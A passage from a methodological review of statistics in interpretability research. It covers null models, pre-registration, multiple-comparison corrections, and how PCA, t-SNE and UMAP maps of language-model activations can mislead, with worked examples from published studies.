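| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well. | Two unrelated directions predict the model's outputs equally well. | Search for rivals with the same risk. |
| Mismatch | The researcher measured something other than what the claim is about. | A probe reads sentiment, and the researcher reports that the model uses it. | Compare the wording of the claim with the quantity measured. |

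More data helps only with estimation error. For the other three, it gives a more precise estimate of an unhelpful number. Non-identifiability has two sources with different remedies. If there is too little evidence to choose between explanations, researchers can restrict the admissible class, for instance to simpler probes. If the network contains several mechanisms that would each produce the behaviour, researchers need more varied queries, usually more targeted interventions. A preference for simple explanations may not be enough to choose between the mechanisms, as the paper shows with a small network that has two interchangeable pathways.

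If an explanation answers every query correctly, dropping awkward queries can only let more explanations tie with it. If several explanations still tie, the honest course is to report all of them.

### Eight things to fix in advance

Suppose a researcher claims that a 12-layer language model judges film reviews using a direction that represents the reviewer's verdict. For each layer, the researcher has computed the direction from the average activation on 500 negative reviews to the average on 500 positive ones. The researcher then asks the model whether a new review is positive. The model's margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gives the right answer to the probability it gives the wrong one.

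| To fix in advance | Entry for the invented claim |
|---|---|
| Model and inputs | One named version of the model, and 1,000 new film reviews, half of them positive, with star ratings deleted |
| Strength of the claim | Use: the model relies on the direction. The claim does not cover how the model computes it. |
| Predicted direction and size of effect | Setting the strength along the direction to its average value lowers the mean margin by about half. |
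| Threshold | A fall of at least 30 per cent at one or more layers |
| Null model | The same procedure run 999 times with the positive and negative labels shuffled |
| Rival hypothesis | The direction tracks cheerful and gloomy words. On 200 extra reviews whose words and verdict conflict, its strength should follow the words if the rival is right and the verdict if the claim is right. |
| Number of comparisons | 12, from one direction at each of 12 layers and a single measure |
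| Result that counts as refutation | The confidence interval for the fall lies wholly below 30 per cent at every layer, or the strength follows the words at the layer with the largest fall. |

The researcher needs a threshold as well as a null model because an effect can be larger than chance would produce and still be too small to support the claim. Suppose the largest fall is 12 per cent, with an interval from 9 to 15, and none of the 999 shuffled directions causes as large a fall. The direction clearly matters a little, but the claim that the model relies on it has failed because the whole interval is below the 30 per cent threshold. If the largest fall is 33 per cent, with an interval from 24 to 42, the result is inconclusive and the researcher needs more reviews. The 30 per cent threshold is a judgement about what "relies on" means. Someone else might choose 50, but stating the figure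 lets both see what they disagree about.

The right null model depends on the claim. *The Dead Salmons* lists several that take little compute, including networks with random weights, networks with one block reset, randomly rotated activations, shuffled labels and half-trained checkpoints. A network with random weights would be useless here because it cannot judge reviews. It has no margin to lose, so almost any direction in the trained model would beat it. Randomly rotated activations are just as useless for testing whether an ordinary linear probe can read a property, because the probe can learn the rotated direction and do equally well. They make sense for a claim about single neurons, because a rotation mixes the neurons' activations.

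A useful rival explanation fits the data collected so far as well as the claim does, but predicts different results elsewhere. Lee and colleagues describe a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors. A neuron that helps produce masculine words might track the profession, which would be a bias, or just the gender. Both explanations fit every training example, so telling them apart requires other sentences, such as ones about men who are not doctors. A researcher who never names the rival explanation has no reason to collect those sentences.

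### How many null runs are enough?

The null runs yield a p-value, the probability of a result at least as large as the observed one if nothing but the null process is at work. With B null runs, the Monte Carlo estimate is

p = (1 + the number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

If the observed result is one more draw from the null process, it is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 results, so it ranks first with probability 1/(B + 1), ignoring ties. The added 1 counts the observed result. Without it, a researcher whose result beat every null run would report a probability of zero, which no finite number of runs can justify.

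With B = 100 runs, p cannot go below 1/101, or 0.0099. That is low enough for one test at the usual level of 0.05, for which even 20 runs would be enough, but not for tests on 12 layers. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05/12 = 0.00417. For 1/(B + 1) to be that low, B must be at least 239. With 100 runs, no layer could pass, however real the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons* used 100 random copies when it tested probes on BERT, a 12-layer language model, so none of its layer-by-layer results could survive this correction.

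With the 999 runs in the invented example, a layer passes if at most three null results are at least as large as the observed one, since (1 + 3)/1,000 = 0.004. But the correction covers only the comparisons the researcher counts. If the researcher had also tried four ways of estimating the direction and three measures of harm, there would be 12 × 4 × 3 = 144 comparisons, and B, the number of null runs, would have to be at least 2,879 for any of them to pass.

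The researcher can use fewer runs by shuffling the labels once per run, applying the same shuffle at all 12 layers and recording only the largest fall. The formula then compares the largest observed fall with these largest null falls. Because each null run includes its own search for the best layer, the p-value accounts for the search, and 100 runs are enough at a level of 0.05. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the layer on one set of reviews and test it once on another.

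*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that no dead salmon (a spurious finding) can pass a test against fully randomised networks. This is slightly too strong, because at a significance level of 0.05 up to one random network in 20 will still pass. The paper also rightly calls the test a low bar. Passing it rules out one null process, but does not show that the effect is large, that no other explanation fits, or that the researcher measured the right thing.

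### What happened when researchers fixed their criteria first

Pre-registration means putting hypotheses, measures and thresholds in a dated record before seeing the results. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) found that the word hardly appeared in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. By 2026, a few interpretability researchers had tried it.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* set four numerical thresholds for a specification of a small transformer that keeps track of nested brackets. The paper applied them first to the network from which it had derived the specification, and then to four more networks that shared that network's input and output weights but had learned everything in between separately.

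| What the bar compares | Required | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (divergence) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.000024 to 0.000190; three of four pass |
| Weights (squared error) | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Predicted and measured effects of ablation (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | Same measurement as for patching |

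The original network missed the output threshold by a factor of 1.74, and the paper reports the miss without softening the claim. It also acknowledges that the three passes are worthless as evidence. The specification was an annotated copy of the trained weights, so the weights had to match. The two correlations had to be nearly perfect because the prediction method, integrated gradients, gives the measured effect by mathematical identity. The original plan named another method, which was replaced after it failed, producing correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 on five networks. A threshold fixed in advance constrains very little if the researcher can later change the quantity that has to meet it.

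The paper also describes a decoy, a copy of the network that could no longer tell neighbouring bracket depths apart. The decoy's divergence was almost a thousand times larger than the real network's. Researchers should specify this kind of check in advance. If a deliberately wrong explanation also meets the criterion for passing, they should replace the criterion before running the test.

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, registered a verdict for every possible outcome. Holonomy here measures how much a pair of axes rotates, per unit of area, when carried around a tiny loop in activation space. Richards predicted at least 25 per cent more holonomy in planes spanned by two sparse-autoencoder directions that are active on an input than in planes spanned by one active and one inactive direction. The prediction would count as corroborated if the 95 per cent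 confidence interval lay wholly above that threshold, falsified if wholly below, inconclusive if it straddled the threshold, and undefined if the planes were not comparable.

Across 390 activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, the planes with two active directions had about a quarter less holonomy (interval 14 to 36 per cent), so the prediction was false. Another prediction, about how random planes would rank, had an undefined result because too few of them matched the others in size. Richards also writes that the planes with two active directions had "materially less" holonomy, which goes beyond the registered rule. The rule's standard for an increase was 25 per cent, and the equivalent decrease is 20 per cent (1/1.25 = 0.8). That figure lies inside the interval, so the evidence for a material decrease is inconclusive.

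Registering the analysis did not establish what caused the difference Richards found. The procedure had picked the most strongly active pairs of directions, so strength of activation could explain the result as well as meaning could. A check after the main analysis also found that distortion in the measuring procedure accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the gap. Fixing the analysis beforehand protects against estimation error caused by searching, but it does not ensure that the measure matches the claim.

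Li and Sreedhar's *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) gives the most complete record of how registered predictions turned out. They studied a small language model that learns during training to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", and later loses the rule although the training text still contains evidence for it. Of their 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. They also listed in advance seven results that would count as outright refutations, and two of these occurred. In one, adding more evidence for the lost rule to the training text failed to restore it. Because they reported the failures as well as the successes, readers can see that they were good at predicting which rules survive but bad at predicting how much evidence a rule needs.

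### Proposals for the whole field

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want authors to state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which a causal conclusion follows from a measurement. Registering a threshold does not show that those conditions hold. For example, suppose that copying an activation from one run into another changes the output. That shows the model normally works through that component only if the copying did not activate a usually dormant pathway. Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, authors would supply a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a statement of what finding would count against it. They would also discuss how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

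Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to show the need for writing such things down. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part and four did not state them. By the audit's criteria, none contained a full falsifiability test, though three had a partial one. Five used a performance score to support a causal claim without distinguishing the two. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person did the coding, so the results are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

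They then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, who found no dedicated section in any of them. This is their weakest finding, though they present it as their most robust. The coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed a section in the body of a paper. They also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The argument for disclosure is therefore better support for it than the audit is.

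Lee and colleagues set a broader standard, that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim about the cause of a fault would need a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria of success. A reproducible one would hold up across runs and on new kinds of input, and a predictive one would anticipate failures that nobody has yet seen. They grade four families of methods and find that none meets all three demands:

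| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which must predict through concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The falsifiability grades are hard to interpret because one method can support claims of very different strength. For example, "This attention map is informative" is unfalsifiable, but the same map can be used to make a claim that would be easy to refute if it were false: "Blocking attention to the word that this map highlights will change the answer in at least half of these 500 sentences."

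In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) worry about how work is scrutinized after publication. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism and couldn't be compared because their methods differed. A third paper later found that both were partly right. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failures and criticisms at any time, and would gradually turn the lessons into shared guidelines for reviewers. Their first examples of such guidelines are to run the method on a null baseline, test it on random or complete data instead of chosen examples, and report negative cases.

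Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to stay minimal and open to revision, and they warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* supports this warning, because three of its thresholds were certain to be met given how the test was constructed. Lan and colleagues also say that nobody should trust an audit system until people have tried and refined it in practice, which has not happened yet.

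### When a prediction fails, what is to blame?

The Duhem–Quine problem affects every entry on the list. A hypothesis implies a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments and conditions, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this holist underdetermination and distinguishes it from contrastive underdetermination, in which rival theories fit the same evidence. Non-identifiability is the statistical form of contrastive underdetermination.

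If the prediction fails, a supporter of the claim about film reviews could always blame the tool, here the procedure for estimating and removing the direction. This excuse is less reasonable if earlier checks have shown that the tool works. Suppose the claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, the tool independently has a 70 per cent chance of working, and the prediction succeeds only if the claim is true and the tool works. The prediction then fails with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. The probability that the claim is true and the tool faulty is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so after a failure the claim still has a probability of 0.15/0.65, or about 23 per cent. If earlier checks had raised confidence in the tool to 95 per cent, the same failure would reduce the probability of the claim to about 5 per cent.

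The difference is greater for a convinced supporter. Someone who starts out 90 per cent sure of the claim is still 73 per cent sure after a failure with the unchecked tool, but only 31 per cent sure after a failure with the checked one. Auxiliary assumptions therefore need tests of their own, with criteria set before the main result is known. For the invented claim they might look like this:

| Auxiliary assumption | Check | If the check fails |
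|---|---|---|
| The model can judge these reviews. | It gets at least 85 per cent right before any intervention. | Choose an easier task. |
| The researcher estimated the direction well. | Two halves of the original reviews give nearly the same direction. | Collect more reviews and start again. |
| The removal does no general damage. | Accuracy on an unrelated grammar task falls by less than two points. | Leave that layer unscored. |
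| The procedure can detect reliance on a direction. | It succeeds on a small network built to rely on one. | Repair the procedure. |

Li and Sreedhar left eight predictions unscored because of checks like these. One check voids a measurement when the instrument fails its preconditions, and another voids an intervention that damages unrelated abilities. In one experiment, they changed some of the pronouns after girls' names in the training text from "she" to "he" and predicted how this would weaken the model's use of the rule that girls' names take "she". At the middle level of replacement, the model stopped following the rule in all three training runs, as predicted. But in two of the runs it had also lost unrelated abilities, so Li and Sreedhar did not count the result as a success.

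Researchers could escape refutation by inventing checks like these after the test to void unwelcome results. Li and Sreedhar's theory of how much evidence a rule needs failed both of its ranking predictions, and they then discovered that their counting program had not recognised any girls' names in the web text. They could have used this fault to void the results, but they reported it and still scored both predictions as failures.

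Successful predictions have the same weakness. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* discusses a Dutch trial in which a statistician calculated how likely it was that so many incidents had happened during one nurse's shifts by chance. The calculation needed extra assumptions, and unless someone had verified them independently, a tiny probability might have meant only that one of them was false. In the film-review test, the p-value might be small only because the real direction holds more of the variation in the activations than the shuffled ones do, so removing it disturbs the model more. A second set of null directions that hold as much variation as the real one would test this.

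### Work that looks for hypotheses

Researchers who are still looking for a hypothesis have nothing to list in advance. For example, someone browsing a sparse autoencoder's dictionary cannot say beforehand how many comparisons they will make, and does not need to. *The Dead Salmons* exempts such exploratory work from its framework, and *Preregistering NLP Research* recommends that authors mark each part of a study as exploratory or confirmatory.

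Authors sometimes present a result they found by browsing as though they had predicted it. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) explains that this practice, called hypothesising after the results are known, makes readers overconfident because the finding is more likely to be a false positive. If a researcher looks through 2,000 dictionary entries and reports the one that best tracks legal language, a p-value of 0.001 is weak evidence, because about two entries would reach that level by chance.

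*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) disputes the value of distinguishing confirmatory from exploratory research. If "confirmatory" just means "pre-registered", it is circular to call registered research more credible because it is confirmatory. If the word means that the hypothesis came before the analysis, registration records what particular researchers knew at the time, which the paper argues has no bearing on how well the evidence supports the hypothesis. This is partly right, since a result is no weaker because it surprised the researcher. But a reader needs to know how many results the researcher looked through, and without a record made at the time, even the researcher may not remember.

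Interpretability researchers can avoid much of this dispute because the model is still available after the exploration. They can usually collect new inputs and test a discovery on them, which a historian or an astronomer often cannot do. But because experiments take little effort, it is also easy to try dozens of variants and forget them. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore includes pilot work in its template. Researchers disclose how many prompt versions they tried, which models they used, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. For the film-review claim, the researcher would similarly list the layers, datasets and ways of computing a direction they had already tried.

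A dated file cannot prove that its author wrote the prediction before running the model, and anyone can run a public model. Li and Sreedhar partly address this by registering predictions about a group of finished training runs that they have set aside and say nobody has evaluated. Registering a prediction about a model before its developer releases it would be a stronger safeguard.

In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), written partly as a dialogue, one speaker fears that registration will become a badge of honour and that supervisors will steer students away from exploration. That would be a loss. The main idea of *Polymorphism Is Rotation* is that separately trained networks hold the same information in rotated coordinates. This idea came from an unplanned search for why the four other networks had missed the thresholds, so on those networks it was an exploratory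 finding. The paper then tested it on nine separately trained language models from the public Pythia family, where it largely held up.

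## When does a low-dimensional map of activations show real structure?

Researchers often start exploring a network by plotting its activations. They collect the activations for a few thousand inputs, reduce each set to two numbers, colour the points by some property and look for groups, lines and loops. Some distances on the plot will always be wrong. On a sheet of paper, three points can all lie 1 apart, but four cannot. If four points form a square with sides of 1, its diagonals are 1.41. In a 4,000-dimensional activation space, 4,001 points can all be equally far apart. Each mapping method distorts different distances, so the same shape may be meaningful on one kind of map and not on another.

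### How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP make a map

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation and finds the direction along which the points vary most. Each later direction is the one with the most remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. A point's coordinates along these directions are its principal components. Projecting onto the first two directions gives the smallest total squared error of any flat two-dimensional projection. Projection never increases the distance between points, so points that are far apart on a PCA map are also far apart in the full activation space. Points that touch on the map may still differ greatly along a direction that PCA dropped. PCA drops the directions with the least variance, even if the model uses them.

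t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together. It works in four steps:

1. For each point i, it gives every other point a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σᵢ²), where d is their distance in activation space. It chooses σᵢ so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, the perplexity, usually between 5 and 50.
2. It averages the two weights for each pair and scales the results so that they sum to 1 over all pairs. This gives p for each pair.
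3. It places the points on a plane and computes q for each pair, which is proportional to 1/(1 + D²), where D is their distance on the map. These values also sum to 1.
4. It moves the points little by little to reduce the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all pairs.

This sum penalises lost neighbours more than false ones. Suppose a pair with p = 0.01 ends up far apart, with q = 0.0001, and all other pairs keep their correct proportions. The sum is then 0.036. For the opposite mistake, with p = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, the sum is only 0.009.

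UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default. The link to the nearest one has strength 1, and the other links weaken the farther those neighbours lie beyond it, at a rate that UMAP sets separately for each point. It then arranges the points on the map to minimise the sum over pairs of w ln(w/v) + (1 − w) ln((1 − w)/(1 − v)), where w is the strength of the link and v is a similarity that falls with distance on the map. The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart.

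Both t-SNE and UMAP measure distance relative to how crowded each neighbourhood is. UMAP gives the link between a point and its nearest neighbour full strength whether they are 0.1 or 10 apart. As a result, a tight cluster and a loose one can appear the same size on the map, and the gap between two clusters doesn't reliably show how far apart they are in the original data.

A t-SNE map can show clusters even when the data has none. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) maps 500 points drawn from a single Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the map has distinct clumps.

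The best-known criticism of these maps came from biology, where researchers use them to sort cells by gene activity. In *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that reducing such data to two dimensions inevitably distorts it badly. They wrote a program that arranged cells in the shape of an elephant, and the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on their measures of distance within and between cell types. Lause, Berens and Kobak replied in 2024 that these were the wrong measures. They agreed that the maps do not preserve distances, but found that t-SNE and UMAP were much better than the elephant at keeping cells next to their true neighbours and among cells of their own type.

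The defence covers neighbourhoods but not distances, which seems right for activations too. A t-SNE map provides some evidence that two inputs are neighbours, but almost none that cluster A is more like B than like C. Researchers can check the latter claim directly by computing distances in the full activation space.

### Smooth curves from a random walk

PCA has no such trouble with distance, but it has artefacts of its own. Suppose that each point in a sequence is the previous point plus an independent random step with an average of zero. Nothing guides such a path. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does with it when the path is long and the space has many more dimensions than the path has steps. With n steps, the variance of component k is proportional to

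1 / (2 × (1 − cos(πk/n)))

When k is small compared with n, this is close to n²/(π²k²), so the variance falls as 1/k². Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the share of the variance in component k is

6/(π²k²)

That is 61 per cent for the first component, 15 per cent for the second and 7 per cent for the third. (An intermediate formula in the paper divides by n(n + 1)/2, the total before anyone subtracts the mean, which is about three times too large. The final formula is right because the shares are then rescaled to sum to 1.)

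The path also looks orderly because its coordinate on component k at step t is proportional to cos(πkt/n). The first component traces half a wave and the second a full one. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the curves matched the formula closely.

They were concerned with plots of a network's weights during training, in which others had noted that two components hold most of the variance. When they analysed real training runs, including one of a large image classifier, the variance was distributed much like that of a random walk with a steady drift. The same warning applies to some plots of activations. In a standard language model, each layer adds an update to the activation it receives, so the path from layer to layer is also a running sum. An arc on a plot of that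 path is little evidence of an orderly computation until the researcher has compared it with paths whose steps have the same lengths but random directions.

PCA can produce wave-like patterns even when the data did not come from a sequence of steps. Novembre and Stephens showed in 2008 that these patterns appear in PCA of genetic data whenever genetic similarity falls with geographic distance. Earlier researchers had interpreted them as traces of ancient migrations.

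The same mathematics can produce a circle without a model or any arithmetic with dates. For example, the similarity between two days of the week (here, the dot product of their vectors) might depend only on how many days apart they are: 1 for a day and itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. The first two principal components of any seven vectors with these similarities place the days at the corners of a regular heptagon, in calendar order, and account for 72 per cent of the variance.

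Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that written language has a rough symmetry, because how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. From this they derived a circle of months in simple word embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from how often words occur near each other. Their predictions also matched large language models. The circle remained even when they deleted every sentence that mentioned two months. It is therefore a real pattern in the activations rather than an artifact of PCA, but a model could acquire it from word statistics without ever calculating a date.

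### High variance does not mean high importance

Researchers often justify a map by the share of variance it retains. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether that share reflects what a network computes. They trained a small network to report two facts about strings of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one fixed digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new strings.

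Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on an easy feature and a hard one. In the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with the hard feature's values mixed together in both. The hard feature was in later components, so someone reading only the plot could wrongly conclude that the network had learned just the easy one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. The share of variance a feature explains therefore depends partly on how simple it is and when the network learned it, even if the output relies on both features equally.

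A stricter test is to put the simplified activations back into the network and see whether it behaves the same way. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to small language models trained on balanced brackets, such as "([]){}". The language had 20 types of bracket, and the training examples nested them up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does so with an attention head, which compares a vector from the current position (the query) with vectors from earlier positions (the keys) and reads from the positions whose keys match best.

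The group simplified the queries and keys using either singular value decomposition (SVD), which here works like PCA without subtracting the average, or clustering, which replaces each vector with the centre of its cluster. They fitted both methods on 1,000 training sequences, then compared the simplified and original models on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets, on new patterns, and on deeper nesting.

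The simplified model kept only four of the 32 dimensions but made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The original was right about 75 per cent of the time on deeper nesting, and a version with eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases that the original got right. The low-dimensional version seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lost the finer details needed for unfamiliar input.

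Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models that they trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only cases that the original model got right. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the program. When they kept 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated words was 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no visible gap, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

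A simplified model can also make the original look better than it is. When the group made the bracket model's head read only from its best match, the simplified model agreed with the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. A researcher who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting. The simplified models were generally less faithful on inputs unlike the training data, so a close match on familiar data is weak evidence that a map will predict behaviour on unfamiliar data.

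### Do categories have a special geometry?

A dispute over how language models represent categories shows how hard it can be to choose a null model. A language model scores each possible next token (a word or part of a word) using that token's unembedding vector, a list of numbers. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) gave each category, such as "animal" or "mammal", a vector based on the tokens that belong to it. They reported that in Google's Gemma-2B, the difference between a subcategory's vector and its parent category's vector is perpendicular to the parent's vector, so "mammal" minus "animal" is perpendicular to "animal". They also reported that sibling categories form the corners of simple solid shapes (polytopes).

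In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a blog post for the same conference, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the analysis on cases where it should have failed. The vectors for joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of random, unrelated objects produced the same right angles and solid shapes, as did real categories when the group replaced the trained vectors with random ones.

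They blamed high dimensions and a preparatory step called whitening, which stretches the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction. If there are no more tokens than dimensions, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular. Gemma has far more tokens than its 2,048 dimensions, but random vectors in a space that large are nearly perpendicular anyway. Their cosines typically differ from zero by about 1/√2048, or 0.02.

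A small example shows why meaningless categories then pass. Take six tokens with perpendicular vectors a to f, each of length 1, and declare that a, b and c form a category. Let its vector be their average, m = (a + b + c)/3. The step from the category to its member a is a − m, and its dot product with m is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, a perfect right angle. (Golechha and colleagues give a similar example but add the vectors instead of averaging them. The dot product is then −2, so their version fails, though their point stands.)

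Park conceded in a reply that the first version of the paper lacked adequate baselines, and added two. One assigns each subcategory a random parent. The angles were then no longer right angles, which Park took as evidence that high dimensions alone do not explain the result. This doesn't follow, because a wrong parent also removes the right angle when the vectors are pure noise. In the example with six tokens, if the random parent of a is r = (d + e + f)/3, the cosine between a − r and r is −0.5, although none of these vectors means anything.

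Park's other baseline shuffles the vectors among the tokens, which is a fairer comparison because it keeps the nesting of the categories and destroys only their meaning. A test on words left out of the calculation would also be informative, because only a real category's vector should help identify new members. In the six-token example, the average of a and b represents a made-up category and has a dot product of zero with c.

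In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) predicted another pattern that random vectors would not reproduce. Words occur together more often when they are closer in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree. Given this, they proved that the main directions of variation should separate the large branches first and the smaller ones later. In their example, one component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found the pattern in simple word embeddings and in Gemma 2B.

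This suggests that both sides were partly right. The right angles and solid shapes are poor evidence, because nonsense produces them too. The hierarchy is real, but Nava and Wyart conclude that a model can have it without any special mechanism for hierarchies.

### Maps that researchers tested by changing the model

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) asked whether their principal components meant anything. They had trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The vectors the networks learned for these numbers formed a helix when plotted on three principal components. The helix needed further support, because principal components of smooth data can look like waves.

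They first kept only the leading components, set the rest to zero and ran the network on the result. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the accuracy. They also compared their plots with the usual signs of false waves, in which each component has its own frequency and the slowest waves hold the most variance. Their components showed other patterns, including a split between even and odd proton numbers. Smoothness alone would not produce that split, because it makes neighbouring numbers similar.

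Kitouni and colleagues then fitted a helix to the points and changed its shape. Lengthening it shifted all the predicted energies by a constant amount, and widening it sharpened the downward curves in the predictions. They link these effects to two terms in a standard formula for binding energy. The changes in the predictions are good evidence that the network uses the arrangement. The evidence for the link to the formula is weaker, because they judged the match by resemblance and fitted the helix to the part of the plot that looked most like one.

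The circle of weekdays is the most thoroughly tested example. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They then gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems. Mistral 7B did about as well on weekdays and slightly worse on months. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems, close to guessing, so a circle on a map doesn't show that a model can do the arithmetic.

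To test whether Mistral and Llama use the circle, Engels and colleagues located it within the first five principal components of the activation at the day's name. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day's answer almost as strongly as replacing the entire activation did. The circle therefore carries the information about the day that the later layers use. If the answers had stayed the same, the claim that the models use the circle would have failed.

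*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) showed that Llama-3.1-8B does not do calendar arithmetic by rotating around the circle. One circle holds the input and another holds the output, but the addition happens elsewhere. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for ordinary numbers, and then turns 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied in the opposite direction, it tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. The sum forms at layer 18, but no reliable circle for the answer appears at that position until layers 22 to 25.

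A further claim is that the circle is continuous, so a point between Monday and Tuesday stands for something in between. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts Monday's point towards Sunday, and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, confirmed these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Clock times moved a day's point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

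Gupta and colleagues then asked the model to complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday's point halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction off the circle shifted it by one to two hours. When phrases expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", points moved from one of the days towards the centre rather than around the ring, so they did not fill the gaps between days either.

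In 32,799 passages of ordinary web text, the points for each day of the week were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the surrounding words, which moved all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that common shift, seven separate clusters remained. The evidence favours seven separate states over a continuous ring. One can always draw a smooth closed curve through seven points, so the curve on such a map comes from the person who fitted it. The result may not extend to colour or other properties that vary continuously, which they leave for later work.

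### What would refute a claim read off a map?

Each claim that a plot suggests needs its own test. The table assumes that the researcher has fixed the thresholds beforehand.

| Claim read off the map | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| These inputs form separate groups. | In the full activation space, points between the groups are as common as points inside them. |
| Group A is more like B than like C. | In the full activation space, A is on average closer to C. |
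| The curve shows an orderly process. | Random walks with the same step lengths give equally smooth curves and similar shares of variance. |
| These two dimensions hold what the model uses. | The model's predictions change when it runs on those two dimensions alone, especially on unfamiliar inputs. |
| The model uses the position on this circle. | Its answers stay the same when someone changes the position and holds the rest at its average. |
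| Points between two known values stand for values in between. | Moving an activation there has no effect on the model's estimate of the in-between quantity. |
| The arrangement needs a special mechanism in the model. | Embeddings computed from word counts have the same arrangement. |

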